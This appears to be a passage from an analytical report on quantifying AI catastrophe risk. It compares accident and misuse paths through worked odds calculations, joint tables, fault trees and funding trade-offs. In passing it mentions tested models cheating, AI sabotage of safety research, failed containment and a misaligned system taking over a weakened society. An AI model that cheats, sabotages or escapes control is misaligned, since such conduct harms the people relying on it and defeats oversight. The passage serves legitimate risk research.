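| Criminals and spies use AI | 1 | 1.1 |
| Attackers need less skill and fewer people | 1 | 1.3 |
| Weapons safeguards sometimes fail | 1 | 1.1 |
| Controls lag behind capabilities | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Newer models cheat less; safeguards improve | 0.8 | 0.8 |
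| Product | 2.9 | 1.5 |

The factors can be multiplied only if each one measures what its evidence adds to the evidence in the rows above it, which is partly why the factors in the table are small. The products round to 3 and 1.5.

Both paths start at 2%, which is odds of 2:98. For accidents, the odds become 6:98, a probability of 5.8%. For misuse, they become 3:98, or 3.0%. An accident now looks about twice as likely as misuse, but that depends on the equal starting points.

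| Prior | Accident after the evidence | Misuse after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| 6% | 16.1% | 8.7% |

The evidence multiplies the odds of an accident by 3, while moving from the lowest prior to the highest multiplies them by about 32. If accident starts at 0.2% and misuse at 6%, misuse ends up about 15 times as likely. If the priors are swapped, accident ends up more than 50 times as likely. Even a small difference between the priors can cancel the effect of the evidence. If accident starts at 2% and misuse at 4%, they end up at 5.8% and 5.9%.

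The combined evidence would have to multiply the odds by 32 to raise a forecaster's estimate from 0.2% to 6%, and nothing in the tests and reports of 2025 and 2026 comes close to that for a catastrophe on this scale. The choice of reference class matters much more than whether the cheating results deserve a factor of 1.2 or 1.5.

### Paths that share causes

Both kinds of catastrophe could happen in the same decade, even though each catastrophe is assigned to only one path. The two paths also aren't independent, because the same weak controls can let a model escape or a thief break in, and a company that hurries may neglect both dangers. OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that its incidents happened because it had lacked sufficient security controls and its models had improved faster than it expected. Many security experts think basic controls could have prevented a lot of these incidents.

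Suppose there is a 50% chance that security at the leading developers stays weak. If it does, the chance of an accidental catastrophe is 10% and the chance of one from misuse is 5%. If security is strong, the chances are 1.6% for an accident and 1% for misuse. These figures average to the 5.8% and 3.0% in the worked example. For simplicity, suppose also that the two paths are independent once we know whether security is weak or strong.

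| Security | Accident only | Misuse only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4.75% | 2.25% | 0.25% | 42.75% |
| Strong | 0.79% | 0.49% | 0.01% | 48.71% |
| Total | 5.54% | 2.74% | 0.26% | 91.46% |

The chance of at least one catastrophe is 8.5%. Adding 5.8% and 3.0% gives 8.8%, which is too high because it counts the 0.26% in the "both" column twice. The error is small here but grows as the probabilities rise. The table is more useful than a sum because it also shows how the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on security, with 14.5% under weak security and 2.6% under strong security.

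One path can also lead to another. Anthropic's February report treats sabotage by AI models mainly as something that makes other catastrophes more likely, for example by corrupting safety research. According to the report, if sabotage raised the probability of a global catastrophe by half, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how several lesser harms could combine. Unemployment could cause unrest, repeated attacks could exhaust institutions, wealthy people could shield themselves from the damage and lose interest in fixing it, and disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what is wrong. A society in that condition would be easier for a misaligned system to take over. In the joint table, "weak institutions" could replace weak security. Bales argues only that this scenario is plausible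 enough to study, and gives no probability. Interactions can also reduce risk. For example, a dramatic accident might lead governments to regulate AI in ways that also prevent misuse. The forecaster therefore also has to judge whether an interaction raises or lowers the risk.

### What event trees and similar methods can do

Engineers have formal methods for this kind of problem. An event tree starts from one event, such as a burst pipe, and branches forward as each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study applied both to nuclear power plants in 1975. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that point to it. It can therefore represent a shared cause, such as weak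 security.

An early fault tree for AI appears in Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. A superintelligence causes a catastrophe in their model only if six conditions all hold:

- It is possible for an AI to improve itself to that level.
- People build such an AI.
- Containment fails.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It doesn't make its own goals safe.
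- Nothing deters it.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because many of the quantities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

A decade later, researchers are adding numbers for some kinds of misuse. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, reviews a method that splits the risk from cyberattacks into the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at every step and the damage. Experts use test results to help estimate how much AI changes each quantity, and a simulation turns their estimates into a range for annual damage. The results can identify the step that stops most attackers, and so where a defence would help most. Building the model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because people have to state their assumptions to build it.

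Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although a language model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Ignoring such links can greatly change the result. In the earlier example of a four-step attack, the chance of success rises from about 0.1% to 18% if one underlying skill determines whether every step succeeds. Modelling the links takes a lot of work, since five inputs have 10 pairs and ten inputs have 45. In a Bayesian network, a variable with ten yes-or-no causes can require 1,024 separate probabilities.

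Nobody can list every route to an AI catastrophe, so adding up the probabilities of the listed routes may give only a lower bound. Most models also describe a single moment, even though attackers and defenders keep adapting, and standard Bayesian networks cannot represent feedback loops. Nobody can check the results against past catastrophes, as insurers check flood models against past floods. Jackson and colleagues report that small changes in poorly known inputs can greatly change a model's conclusions, and workshop participants doubted that more detail was worth adding when there is so little data.

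These gaps are larger for some paths than for others. Cybersecurity has an established catalogue of the steps attackers take, but loss of control has no equivalent and no past cases from which to build one. If modellers add up the routes they can describe, the total for misuse will be more complete than the total for accidents, and misuse may look more dangerous for that reason alone.

Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the expected damage but both show that one safeguard reduces it more than another, which can be enough for a decision. Such agreement is less reassuring if the modellers all left out the same routes to catastrophe or consulted the same experts. Some projects use language models in place of human experts, which is cheaper but partly circular, because the systems being assessed help to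 assess themselves.

### The likeliest path and the best one to work on

How much effort a path deserves depends on how much that effort would reduce the risk, as well as on how likely the path is. In the worked example, the probability of catastrophe is 5.8% for accident and 3.0% for misuse. Suppose a funder could spend $100 million either on alignment research, which would cut the risk of accident by a twentieth (0.29 percentage points), or on screening customers and orders for dangerous materials, which would cut the risk of misuse by a fifth (0.6 points). Screening would be the better use of the money, even though misuse is less likely, because it would reduce risk by about twice as much.

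The answer can change again depending on how many people each disaster would kill. If an accidental catastrophe would kill 100 million people on average and a deliberate one 5 million, the alignment research would save 290,000 lives in expectation and the screening 30,000. The answer can also change as spending grows, because the first safeguards usually achieve more per dollar than later ones.

Work on a shared cause may reduce risk more than either. In the joint table, moving from weak to strong security lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe by 11.9 points. If spending $100 million cut the probability of weak security from 50% to 40%, that chance would fall by about 1.2 points, twice as much as with the screening. A funder who only compared accidents with misuse might miss this option.

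The same reasoning applies within a path. Barrett and Baum's six conditions must all hold, so halving the probability of any one of them, given the others, halves the total, whether that condition started at 90% or at 10%. The best condition to work on is the one that is easiest to change. Their diagram links possible measures, such as review boards for risky research, to the conditions they would affect. Some measures have side effects. Enhancing human abilities might help people keep up with AI, but enhanced people might also build a dangerous AI.

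### Ranges, single figures and implied weights

Because the results vary so much, some researchers prefer not to give a single probability. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts AI alignment with aerospace, where engineers can calculate the risk of failure. Alignment researchers have no base rates and no manageable list of the ways the systems they study can fail, and those systems keep changing. The paper instead recommends requiring stronger evidence of safety as the possible harm becomes more severe. A single figure such as 5.8% can also mislead, because readers tend to remember the number and forget the assumptions behind it.

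Verbal ratings avoid false precision, but they only rank the risks. When Anthropic rates one risk "very low but not negligible" and another "low", readers can't tell whether the gap is a factor of two or a hundred. A numerical range is clearer, given with the priors that produce each end. In the example, the ranges would be 0.6–16% for accident and 0.3–9% for misuse.

The usual reply to people who refuse to give probabilities is that their choices imply some anyway. For the same money, the funder in the example can cut the risk of accident by 5% through alignment research or cut the risk of misuse by 20%. If the disasters are equally severe, alignment research is the better choice only if accident is more than four times as likely as misuse. A funder who chooses it acts as if that were true, even while declining to compare the probabilities.

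Nobody can allocate money without weighing the paths somehow, but the allocation alone doesn't show how likely the funder thinks each path is. A funder who gives four times as much to alignment as to screening might think accidents are deadlier, know more about alignment, or expect governments to pay for screening. An observer who inferred that the funder considers accidents four times as likely as misuse could be badly wrong.

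The break-even ratio is useful even to someone who distrusts point estimates, because it shows whether the uncertainty affects the decision. If accident were more than four times as likely as misuse under every reasonable pair of priors, or less than four times as likely under every pair, the funder could decide without settling on a figure. In the worked example, the ratio of accident to misuse probability ranges from about 0.07 to more than 50, so the funder must either judge which reference classes deserve more weight or choose something that helps in both cases, such as better security.
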